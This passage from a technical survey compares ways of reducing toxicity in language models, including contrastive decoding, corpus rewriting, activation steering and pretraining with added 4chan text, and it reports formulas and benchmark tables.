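2. They generate 640 texts of up to 256 tokens from the original GPT-2 XL, using contrastive decoding with the toxic copy's log-probabilities subtracted and Li's plausibility limit applied.
3. They tune other models on those texts.

The texts themselves are unremarkable. One is about a football academy, another about climate models. Lu and colleagues explain their effect with an approximation. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the original model and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ those of its toxic copy. If the two are close, the score of a whole text $x$ is roughly

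$$s(x) \approx (\theta - \theta_{\text{toxic}})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $x$ would move the parameters. The score is high when this direction is opposite to the one in which hate speech moved them, so training on high-scoring texts should partly reverse the change that makes a model toxic. This argument applies only to the model that wrote the texts, and their effect on other models has to be tested.

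The table gives toxicity probabilities from Perspective API on ToxiGen prompts about the kinds of groups the hate speech targeted. As a control, Lu and colleagues tuned each model on GPT-2 XL output generated without contrastive decoding. "Low" and "high" refer to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Model | Untreated | DExperts, anti-expert only | Ordinary GPT-2 text, low | UniDetox, low | UniDetox, high |
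|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

At the high learning rate, contrastive text from GPT-2 XL detoxified three larger models from other families. The contrast accounts for only part of this effect, since ordinary GPT-2 text also made OPT and Falcon considerably less toxic. At the same learning rate, the contrastive text lowered the toxicity probability by 0.06 to 0.13 more than ordinary text did, but the comparison is imperfect because training on the contrastive text lasted longer.

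The high rate also reduced LLaMA-2's accuracy on MMLU from 41.7% to 36.3%, a loss of about a third of its lead over random guessing, and made its output much less varied. Perplexity fell slightly, perhaps because the output became more formulaic. Given the same prompt about bisexuality, the tuned GPT-2 XL and OPT used identical words to say that this was the sentiment behind a new study released on Wednesday.

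Lu and colleagues found that the effect of DExperts on perplexity varied considerably between models. At a steering strength of 1.5, it raised the perplexity of Falcon's output from 10.7 to 28.7, but LLaMA-2's only from 8.6 to 9.9. At 1.8, it raised GPT-2 XL's from 17 to 69, but OPT's only from 17 to 26. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength separately for each model, as well as train a toxic copy of each. Training the four toxic copies took 23.5 hours on one GPU, compared with about 4.4 hours for all of UniDetox.

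The comparison is somewhat unfair to DExperts. Lu and colleagues left out the non-toxic expert, which Liu and colleagues had found important for fluency. They also chose each strength to keep perplexity near that of UniDetox. On GPT-2 XL they therefore used 0.1, the lowest value they tried and a twentieth of what Liu and colleagues had used. Even so, DExperts beat UniDetox on Falcon.

### Soft Contrastive Decoding: rewriting the corpus

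Whereas UniDetox generates new text, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use contrastive decoding to rewrite existing toxic text so that developers could keep its content in a training corpus. They prompt Qwen2.5-3B to rephrase a toxic passage acceptably and get the toxic predictions for the contrast from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B tuned on hate speech.

Shao and colleagues found that ordinary contrastive decoding suppresses too many useful words for this task. Their variant, Soft Contrastive Decoding, adjusts the amount of steering at every token:

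1. The program measures the distance $\delta$ between the two models' next-token distributions and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1, $\alpha = \ln(1+\delta)\,/\,(1+\ln(1+\delta))$.
2. It selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most in comparison with the rewriting model. The number selected is $\alpha$ times the size of the vocabulary, with a minimum of 10 tokens and a maximum of half the vocabulary.
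3. It lowers the logit of each selected token $v$ and leaves the others alone:

$$z'[v] = z_{\text{base}}[v] - \alpha\,\big|z_{\text{toxic}}[v]\big|$$

When the two models' predictions are similar, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and the scores barely change. A distance of 1 gives a strength of about 0.41. The absolute value ensures the adjustment always lowers the score, even if the toxic model's logit is negative.

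The program writes 18 versions of each passage at various levels of randomness. It keeps the version that best combines low toxicity, as scored by the open classifier Detoxify, with similarity in meaning to the original.

Shao and colleagues then tuned four models on 640 rewritten passages. The toxicity probability on ToxiGen, as scored by Detoxify, fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, from 0.59 to 0.16 for LLaMA-2 7B, from 0.79 to 0.16 for OPT-6.7B and from 0.59 to 0.13 for Falcon-7B. The abstract gives a fall from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, but 0.42 is the result with UniDetox. The method probably looks better than it is, because Detoxify was used both to choose the rewrites and to score the tuned models. Tuning also made LLaMA-2's output considerably worse, raising its perplexity from 7.5 to 18.4 and halving its variety.

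The toxic model helped in some cases but not in others. For GPT2-XL, prompting alone lowered the toxicity probability only to 0.48, while adding the contrast lowered it to 0.26 (in a simpler version without multiple candidates). For LLaMA-2, ordinary contrastive decoding did as well as the soft variant, with a toxicity probability of 0.15 and lower perplexity. The contrast had almost no effect when the larger Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, apparently because it could rephrase the passages well enough without a second model to steer it.

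Rewriting also keeps some content that a filter would remove. One passage used a slur to claim that Jews were in charge, and the program changed it to "the Jews have taken control", which removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory. The selection step encourages this because it rewards similarity to the original.

Shao and colleagues present the rewritten corpus as ready for pretraining, but they did not pretrain a model on it. All four models had already been trained on ordinary web text, so the experiment shows that a little tuning on rewritten hate speech makes such models less toxic. It doesn't show what a model trained only on the rewrites would learn about toxic language.

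### The two sources in a model without toxic pretraining

If the steered model had read no toxic text in pretraining, a separate toxic model could still supply the predictions to subtract, as with DExperts. The finished UniDetox texts would also still be available. If the developer made the toxic copy from the filtered model, the result would depend on how much the copy could learn from the hate speech, which is also uncertain for an anti-expert.

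A reversed prompt adds no toxic examples from outside the model, so ROSE should fail on a filtered model for the same reason as self-debiasing. The two prompts would give nearly the same predictions, and the subtraction would remove nothing relevant. This expectation comes from the formula, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

The result in that case depends on the details of the formula. The table shows how each kind of subtraction affects the probabilities of three plausible words, each of which is equally likely under both prompts.

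| Word | Before | Li's score | ROSE, α = 0.5 | Anti-expert formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Li's score discards the large model's ranking of the words, so any accidental difference between the probabilities under the two prompts decides the order. If the reversed prompt changed the probabilities to 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, the second word would come first and the first word last. ROSE flattens the distribution but keeps the order in both cases, and because it always picks the top word, its output would not change. The anti-expert formula from DExperts, with a reversed prompt in place of the anti-expert, would leave the distribution unchanged in the first case and alter it only slightly in the second. The noise from a useless reversed prompt therefore depends on the formula and can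 range from negligible to severe.

The closest measurements come from Zhong and colleagues, who tested ROSE with several reversed prompts. ROSE helped more on CValues when the reversed prompt did more harm on its own, which fits the deduction. Subtracting predictions made without a system prompt lowered Alpaca-7B's accuracy on the English version of SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, from 60.2% to 55.1%. A badly chosen contrast can therefore make a model worse, although Alpaca's pretraining data was not filtered in the way imagined here.

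ROSE might still make a filtered model's answers safer. The juggler prompt worked without describing anything toxic, and a model can learn from harmless text what it means to be respectful or decline a request. But that improvement would come from the safe prompt and would not show that the model could recognise an insult.

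## Inference-time intervention on toxicity directions

Inference-time intervention changes the activations from which a model computes its predictions, whereas most of the methods described so far adjust the predictions themselves. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, designed it to make models more truthful, and other researchers later applied it to toxicity. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that adding a multiple of that direction makes the output more truthful or less toxic.

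### From labelled text to a steering direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to a running vector for that token. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 1,024 of them. The method has five steps:

1. The researcher runs the model on labelled texts and records the activation of every head at the last token of each text.
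2. For each head, the researcher trains a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from that head's activation alone, and tests it on texts kept out of training.
3. The researcher selects the heads with the most accurate probes and leaves the others alone.
4. For each selected head, the researcher averages the activations separately for wanted and unwanted texts and subtracts the unwanted average from the wanted one. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is the steering direction.
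5. At every generated token, the program adds a multiple of the direction to the head's activation. The multiple is larger if the head's activations are more spread out along the direction.

With the intervention included, and leaving out the layer's other calculations, the running vector changes as follows:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\Big(\text{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big)$$

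Here $x_l$ is the running vector entering layer $l$, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. The matrix $P_l^h$ maps the vector into the smaller space in which head $h$ works, $\text{Att}$ gathers information from other tokens, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back. The last term is the intervention, which consists of the direction $\theta_l^h$ (zero for heads that were not selected), the standard deviation $\sigma_l^h$ of the head's activations along that direction, and the steering strength $\alpha$.

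Suppose a head's activation has only two numbers, and its average is (3, 2) for toxic comments and (0, −2) for polite ones. The polite average minus the toxic average is (−3, −4), which has a length of 5, so the unit direction is (−0.6, −0.8). If the standard deviation along this direction is 3 and $\alpha = 1$, the program adds (−1.8, −2.4) to every activation. A typical toxic activation moves to (1.2, −0.4), just past the midpoint between the two averages. But a typical polite activation also moves, from (0, −2) to (−1.8, −4.4), which is further from the toxic average than polite text normally is.

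The added vector is the same for every token, so a developer can build it into the model's parameters once. Generation then takes almost no extra time, whereas self-debiasing and DExperts need additional model runs for every token.

### Results on truthfulness

Li and colleagues took their labels from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with 5,918 answers marked true or false. About 56% of the answers are false, so a probe that always predicted "false" would have about 56% accuracy. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, while many others did no better than chance. Some heads therefore separated true answers from false ones even though the model often gave false answers.

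The table compares several directions, each at the steering strength that worked best for it. The score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The loss measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary web text.

| Direction | α | True × informative | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
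| No steering | – | 30.5% | 2.16 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 2.19 |
| The probe's own weights | 15 | 34.8% | 2.21 |
| Difference between averages | 20 | 42.3% | 2.41 |

Steering along a random direction had almost no effect, so the gain does not come from merely disturbing the model. The difference between averages steered better than the probe's weights, although only the probe was trained to separate the labels. This is probably because a probe can tell the two groups apart using only some of the differences between them, while the difference between averages includes all of them, relevant or not. That would also explain why steering with the difference between averages raised perplexity by 28%, more than steering with the probe's weights did.

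On Alpaca, the instruction-tuned LLaMA, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, another tuned version of LLaMA, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but perplexity on web text roughly doubled. Selecting which heads to steer also mattered. When Li and colleagues steered every head in LLaMA-7B, the best score was only 35.4%.

### Toxic components in GPT-2, before and after preference tuning

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the same idea on toxicity, using a simpler procedure. The researchers trained one probe on the residual stream in the last layer of GPT2-medium, using 561,808 labelled Jigsaw comments. The probe was 94% accurate, but that means less if most of the comments were harmless, as they are in other Jigsaw collections. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction in the last layer lowered the toxicity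 score on 1,199 very difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.245, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.6.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that add to the running vector in this direction. Besides attention heads, each layer contains thousands of small units, each with a key and a value. The key determines how strongly the unit responds to the running vector, and the value is what the unit then adds to it. Several units with values close to the toxicity direction promoted recognisable groups of words. One promoted swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

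Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens to these units when developers tune a model to prefer polite text. They tuned a model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations using direct preference optimisation, the training method later used in Self-Reflective Detoxification. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic units were almost unchanged. Tuning had made tiny changes throughout the model, which together shifted the running vector so that it triggered the toxic units less strongly.

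To confirm this, they made the keys of seven toxic units ten times as large, so that the units activated more easily. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above that of the original GPT-2, and perplexity did not rise. Preference tuning had bypassed the toxic components without removing them. The experiment covered only one small model and one tuning method, which penalises large departures from the original model and may therefore have kept the changes slight. Still, a base model can evidently retain its knowledge of toxic text after training that makes its output polite.

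### Toxification reversal: a direction from prompts

In the experiments so far, people's labels showed which texts were toxic, and the model's activations only had to separate them. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, did without the labels. As in self-debiasing, a sentence that announces toxic text brings out the model's knowledge. For every token, the program does the following:

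1. It runs the model on two copies of the text so far, one introduced as toxic and the other as polite.
2. For each attention head, it subtracts the polite copy's activation at the last token from the toxic copy's. The difference is the "toxification direction".
3. It runs the model on the original text with no introduction and subtracts a multiple of that difference from each head's activation.

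In symbols, with $v^-$ for the toxic copy, $v^+$ for the polite copy and $v$ for the original:

$$\Delta v = v^- - v^+, \qquad \tilde{v} = v - \lambda_{\text{norm}}^{0.4}\,\lambda_{\text{sim}}^{0.6}\,\Delta v$$

The factor $\lambda_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \lVert \Delta v \rVert$ strengthens the push in heads that respond more when the introduction changes. The factor $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ lies between 1 and 2 and is larger when the head's current activation resembles its activation at the end of the toxic introduction. The program then rescales each layer's activations to their original overall length, to keep them within the range that later parts of the model normally receive.

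Leong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, generating 25 continuations for each of 9,907 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the output for toxicity with a classifier they trained on the rest of the dataset. Perplexity here measures how well GPT-2 XL predicts the output.

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
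|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 38.2% | 11.3 | 84.2% | 11.9 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 20.3% | 21.1 | 65.5% | 23.3 |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 13.1 | 62.5% | 13.8 |
| DAPT | 18.9% | 19.7 | 57.0% | 22.5 |
| GeDi | 24.8% | 38.2 | 34.2% | 47.4 |
| DExperts | 10.0% | 12.6 | 42.2% | 13.6 |

The comparison with self-debiasing is the most informative, because both methods used the same toxic introduction on the same model. Toxification reversal removed slightly more toxicity and raised perplexity far less, so using the model's knowledge of toxicity to change activations seems to do less damage than using it to change word probabilities. DExperts did better on every measure in the table, using two additional models. Its figures and GeDi's are identical to those in *PG-CE*, which evidently reused them. The finding that GeDi overtakes DExperts on toxic prompts therefore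 comes from only this one experiment.

Leong and colleagues suspect that their classifier scored GeDi and DExperts too favorably, because the helper models in those methods may have learned patterns similar to the classifier's. In a human comparison on 50 prompts, three graduate students judged the output of toxification reversal less toxic than that of DExperts in 18.8% of cases and more toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. This does little to settle which method detoxifies better, because the sample was small and agreement among the raters was only slightly more than half as high as in the self-debiasing study.

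The steering mattered most in the middle and upper layers. The researchers read provisional predictions from intermediate layers for a prompt that ends just before a threatening verb. In the ordinary model, the combined probability of 14 violent verbs reached almost 100% at layer 24 and ended above 20%. With steering, it fell to nearly zero at around layer 16.

Leong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can suppress only the kinds of toxic text that the model learned in pretraining and the introduction brings out. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) has a similar design. It subtracts a difference of the same form but sets the strength using several toxic introductions instead of one.

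*DESTEIN* (2024) replaces human-labeled examples with text generated by a language model. The model writes matching toxic and non-toxic texts, and the method averages the differences between the activations they produce in each attention head. If the steered model has to write the pairs itself, a model trained on data filtered for toxicity might fail at this step. An unfiltered model could write them instead, but the steered model's activations would still have to distinguish the toxic texts from the non-toxic ones.

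### CausalDetox: choosing heads by their estimated effect

An accurate probe does not prove that a head helps to produce toxic text. If most toxic examples are about the same few minorities, a head that only tracks the topic could have an accurate probe, and steering it would change the topic. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, therefore replaced probe accuracy with an estimate of cause and effect, the "probability of necessity and sufficiency":

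$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y,\; Y(Z = z) = y\big)$$

For a feature $Z$ of the head's activation and a toxicity label $Y$, the score is the probability that the text would be toxic with the feature and non-toxic without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from labelled examples. They train a linear model to predict toxicity from the head's activation and 32 numbers that summarise what all the heads have in common, such as topic and style. The score is causal only if those numbers capture the shared influences, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure.

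After choosing the heads, they steer with the difference between average activations, as in the original method. Each example is a pair of texts with similar meanings, one toxic and one not. Some pairs come from ParaDetox, and Vicuna-13B generated the others by paraphrasing texts from ToxiGen and a dataset of implicit hate speech. The table gives Detoxify toxicity scores, averaged over instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B.

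| Test texts | Unsteered | Heads chosen by probe accuracy | Heads chosen by PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen pairs | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.149 |
| Implicit hate pairs | 0.261 | 0.204 | 0.177 |
| ParaDetox | 0.407 | 0.363 | 0.335 |

Selecting heads by causal score gave lower toxicity than selecting them with probes for all four models on all three sets, although in six of the twelve cases the difference was smaller than the reported spread of the probe-based result. The consistency across cases is better evidence than any single figure. A human evaluation of 60 outputs per method from LLaMA-3-8B gave the same ranking, with toxicity ratings of 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with probe-based heads and 0.184 with causal heads. With two raters, the difference between the two kinds of heads amounts to about two ratings in 120.

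Wang and colleagues also built a separate direction for each input, since a threat and a racist stereotype may differ from polite text in different ways. The program finds the training pairs whose activations are most similar to the input's and averages their toxic-to-polite differences, giving closer matches more weight. It then mixes this local direction with the global one:

$$v_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,v_{\text{global}}$$

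With $\lambda = 0.25$, 256 neighbours and 36 heads, the local version gave LLaMA-3-8B a toxicity score of 0.173 on the ToxiGen pairs, compared with 0.183 for the global direction. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8. With only 64 neighbours, the score was 0.236, worse than the global direction's, perhaps because averaging over fewer pairs is noisier. The local version also has to search the training pairs for every input, so its small advantage may not justify the delay.

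### Changing the strength from token to token

The two-dimensional example showed a polite activation moving just as far as a toxic one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, reduce this unnecessary steering with a gate in each layer. The gate is a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how much the current activation $t$ resembles those of toxic text. If $T(t)$ is the fully steered activation, the program uses

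$$\tilde{t} = (1 - h(t))\,t + h(t)\,T(t)$$

where $h(t)$ is the gate's estimate. With a value of 0.9 for the toxic activation in the example and 0.1 for the polite one, the toxic activation would move 2.7 units and the polite one only 0.3, instead of 3 units each.

Each gate was trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, and another 32 harmless sentences were used to define the steering. For every method, the strength was chosen to minimize toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows the toxicity of answers to prompts designed to provoke toxic output.

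| Model | Unsteered | Inference-time intervention | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 16.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

The gate reserves some of the allowed damage for text that needs steering. To show this without printing offensive text, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals. They gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, which had nothing to do with bananas. Under ordinary steering, the model continued with a fragment about computer code. With the gate, it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

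Another option is to steer only some tokens, at a fixed strength. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing those tokens in *Right Token, Right Time*, always with the same direction and the same share of steered tokens. Their simpler rule steers the tokens whose activations are furthest from the desired side. The other rule also keeps a running average of recent misalignment, so a passage that stays on the wrong side is steered more than one that strays for a single word.

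When Gemma 2 2B answered ordinary instructions, steering every token away from toxicity raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random half of the tokens raised it to 30.2, while using the two rules to choose tokens raised it only to 24.5 and 23.9. When only a small share of tokens was steered, the rules also changed the model's behaviour two to three times as much as random choice did in tests on toxicity, fear and sadness. Choosing which tokens to steer therefore seems to avoid much of the damage from constant steering.

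Both approaches use the steered model's activations to find the direction and to decide when to apply it. If a model separated toxic from harmless text poorly, it would be hard to steer, and the program would have little basis for deciding when steering was needed.

### When there is no usable direction

If a model has no representation of toxicity, the two averages should differ only by chance. Suppose they are (1.00, 1.00) for toxic comments and (1.03, 0.96) for polite ones. The difference is (0.03, −0.04), but scaling it to a length of 1 gives (0.6, −0.8), and the program pushes along this accidental direction as hard as it would along a real one. Judging by the random direction in the truthfulness experiment, the model would probably remain about as toxic as before and become only slightly less fluent. The formula from *CausalDetox* doesn't rescale the difference, so its push would be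 almost zero.

A researcher could miss this failure when there are few examples. An activation may contain thousands of numbers, so a linear classifier can separate a few dozen training texts perfectly by fitting noise. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues guard against this by first compressing each activation to five numbers. Testing on new texts also helps, but if a researcher picks the best of many heads, that head may have scored well by chance. If 1,024 useless probes each classified 100 new texts by guessing, the best would score around 66%.

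Toxification reversal would fail somewhat differently. A model that had never read an insult would still respond differently to an introduction containing "toxic" than to one containing "polite", because the words differ. The program would subtract that difference in full, since neither of its scaling factors can fall below 1. The output might become more cheerful or more formal, but there is no reason to expect the subtraction to remove insults in particular.

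### When the direction also carries harmless features

A model's toxicity direction can also overlap with the direction of a useful feature. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, a push of size $s$ along the toxicity direction changes the other feature by $s\cos\varphi$. The other feature doesn't change if the directions are at right angles, but if the cosine is 0.6, a push of 5 units against toxicity also removes 3 units of, say, sadness or medical vocabulary.

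GPT-2's toxicity directions seem to overlap somewhat with those used in harmless text about sex. Lee and colleagues broke 128 toxic units down into their main shared directions. The first promoted insults and swearing, but the next two promoted sexual words, including "intercourse", "breasts" and "girlfriends". Suppressing those two directions would affect sex education and medical advice as well as abuse.

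Some of the overlap may come from the examples rather than the model. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, argue that averaging over a whole dataset mixes in unrelated concepts and weights weak examples the same as clear ones. They instead weight each toxic comment by its influence, an estimate of how much a little extra training on that comment would raise the probability of toxic completions relative to harmless ones. The estimate discounts changes that would disturb the model's other predictions.

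They added these weights to two existing steering methods. With the method that adjusts all layers together, an AI judge found 3.4% of Gemma 2 2B's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts toxic, compared with 4.1% with equal weights and 10.7% without steering. MMLU accuracy was 52.0% with either weighting. With the method that treats each layer separately, the weights lowered Llama 3.2 3B's MMLU accuracy from 51.7% to 27.6%, barely above random guessing. On the prompts designed to provoke toxicity, about 19% of its continuations were toxic with either weighting. Better-chosen examples therefore do not guarantee that steering will preserve the model's other abilities.

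Wang and colleagues' tests of intervention strength on ParaDetox also clearly show the harm of intervening too strongly. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale.

| Model and number of steered heads | α | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
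| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-7B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.411 | 12.6 | 1.97 |
| Qwen-7B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.439 | 17.1 | 1.88 |

LLaMA and Mistral became almost free of toxicity only when their output was close to incoherent. Qwen stayed fluent, but doubling the intervention strength did not make it less toxic, as one would expect if the direction captured little of the difference between toxic and non-toxic text. These tests can't distinguish damage caused by the direction's overlap with harmless features from damage caused by a large push in any direction, which takes activations outside their usual range. A cleaner toxicity direction would reduce only the first kind of damage. Li, Chen and colleagues proposed that a model might learn one if its pretraining data included more toxic text, and they tested this with text from 4chan.

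## Models pretrained with and without 4chan text

Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained similar models on different amounts of 4chan text and tried the same detoxification methods on each, to find out how far the methods depend on toxic pretraining text. They were following up an earlier experiment on pretraining filters, which had measured how well filtered models detect toxic text but not how easily they can be steered.

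### Filtering and toxicity detection

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For several of the models, they scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. Their copy of C4 had not been filtered with the word blocklist, so it contained more toxic text than the usual version.

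To measure how well each model detected toxic text, the researchers tuned it on labelled examples and computed its AUC on new ones. They used ToxiGen and three other test sets, two of them from DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers. They measured toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts without tuning the models.

| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | AUC, ToxiGen | AUC, DynaHate (round 4) | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
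|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 0.914 | 0.857 | 49.6% | 87.8% |
| None | 100% | 0.911 | 0.842 | 41.8% | 84.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 0.905 | 0.819 | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 0.902 | 0.756 | 19.8% | 55.0% |

The strictest filter more than halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, but it lowered toxicity-detection AUC by an average of 5.2% across the four test sets. Nearly all of that loss was on DynaHate. Removing the least toxic documents improved detection on every test set. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The strictest filter also removed 39% of the data, and the model got worse at answering ordinary questions, so some of the loss in detection may come from training on less text overall.

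Because of the tuning, these figures measure how well a filtered model can learn to detect toxicity from labels, which is close to what a GeDi helper has to do. A helper made from a heavily filtered model would probably still recognise most toxic text but miss more of the difficult cases. The gap on DynaHate remained even after 10,000 tuning steps of 128 examples each.

### Adding 4chan text to C4

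Li and colleagues did the opposite and added toxic text to a filtered corpus. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus a varying amount of 4chan text. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and the largest mixture had 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds. According to *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), the 4chan dataset covers about 4 million discussions from /pol/, a board notorious for racist, sexist and obscene posts.

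Every model read the same amount of C4, so differences between them cannot come from a shortage of ordinary text, but the models with 4chan text trained on more text overall. When Li and colleagues compared models at the same number of training tokens, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% 4chan text and 31.4% with 25% 4chan text. Random guessing gives 25%, so all these models were weak, but the 4chan text did not make them noticeably weaker.

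The idea behind the experiment is that a concept that is rare in the training data has to share its direction with more common concepts. Li and colleagues first tested this on tiny transformers whose activations had only four numbers, trained on 12 different sequences. Twelve directions cannot all be at right angles in four dimensions, so some have to overlap. They defined the entanglement of feature $i$, whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

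$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If the directions were spread perfectly evenly, every feature would have an entanglement of at least 0.43. In practice, common sequences had values of about 0.8. Rare sequences started higher and fell towards 0.8 as Li and colleagues added more examples of them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in full-sized models. The more often a subject and an object appeared together in the pretraining data, the better a linear formula described how the model connected them.

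Li and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, using 8,960 texts from ToxiGen. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model pretrained with 25% 4chan text than in the model pretrained with none. There was a clearer increase in the number of highly accurate heads, which are the ones that inference-time intervention steers. Li and colleagues also counted the toxic tokens among the 50 closest to each model's toxicity direction, and found about 6 for the clean model and 11 for the model pretrained with 4chan text.

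Better probes should make steering easier. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 36 datasets, steering worked more reliably when the activations for the two kinds of text were well separated along the line between their averages.

### Results by method

Li and colleagues then applied prompting and inference-time intervention to each model. In the prompt, they asked for respectful, unbiased output free of toxic content. For the intervention, they steered 30 heads at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, listed below as weak, medium and strong. Perspective API scored the continuations of 3,000 prompts from each dataset on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss is again for predicting ordinary web text. Percentages in brackets are reductions from the same model's untreated score.

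| Model and method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompting | 32.12 (22%) | 31.00 (0.5%) | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 (12%) | 24.83 (20%) | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 (32%) | 20.41 (34%) | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 (52%) | 13.33 (57%) | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
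| 10% 4chan, prompting | 29.07 (41%) | 24.84 (46%) | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 (67%) | 20.09 (56%) | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 (83%) | 14.28 (69%) | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 (95%) | 7.11 (85%) | 3.23 |

The model pretrained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model when neither was treated, but less toxic when both were given the same treatment, whichever treatment was used.

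The relative reductions make the 4chan model look better than it is, because it started from a higher score. Prompting lowered its score on RealToxicityPrompts by 21 points, but 15 of those points only cancelled the increase caused by the 4chan text. The other 6 points are an advantage over the clean model, whose score on this dataset hardly changed with prompting. On ToxiGen, where prompting did lower the clean model's score, the advantage was only 3 points. Both models had the same loss after prompting, so this comparison needs no adjustment for lost fluency.

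Li and colleagues also tried further training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers to instructions, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses worse answers. Both methods used general-purpose data not collected for detoxification.

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
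|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

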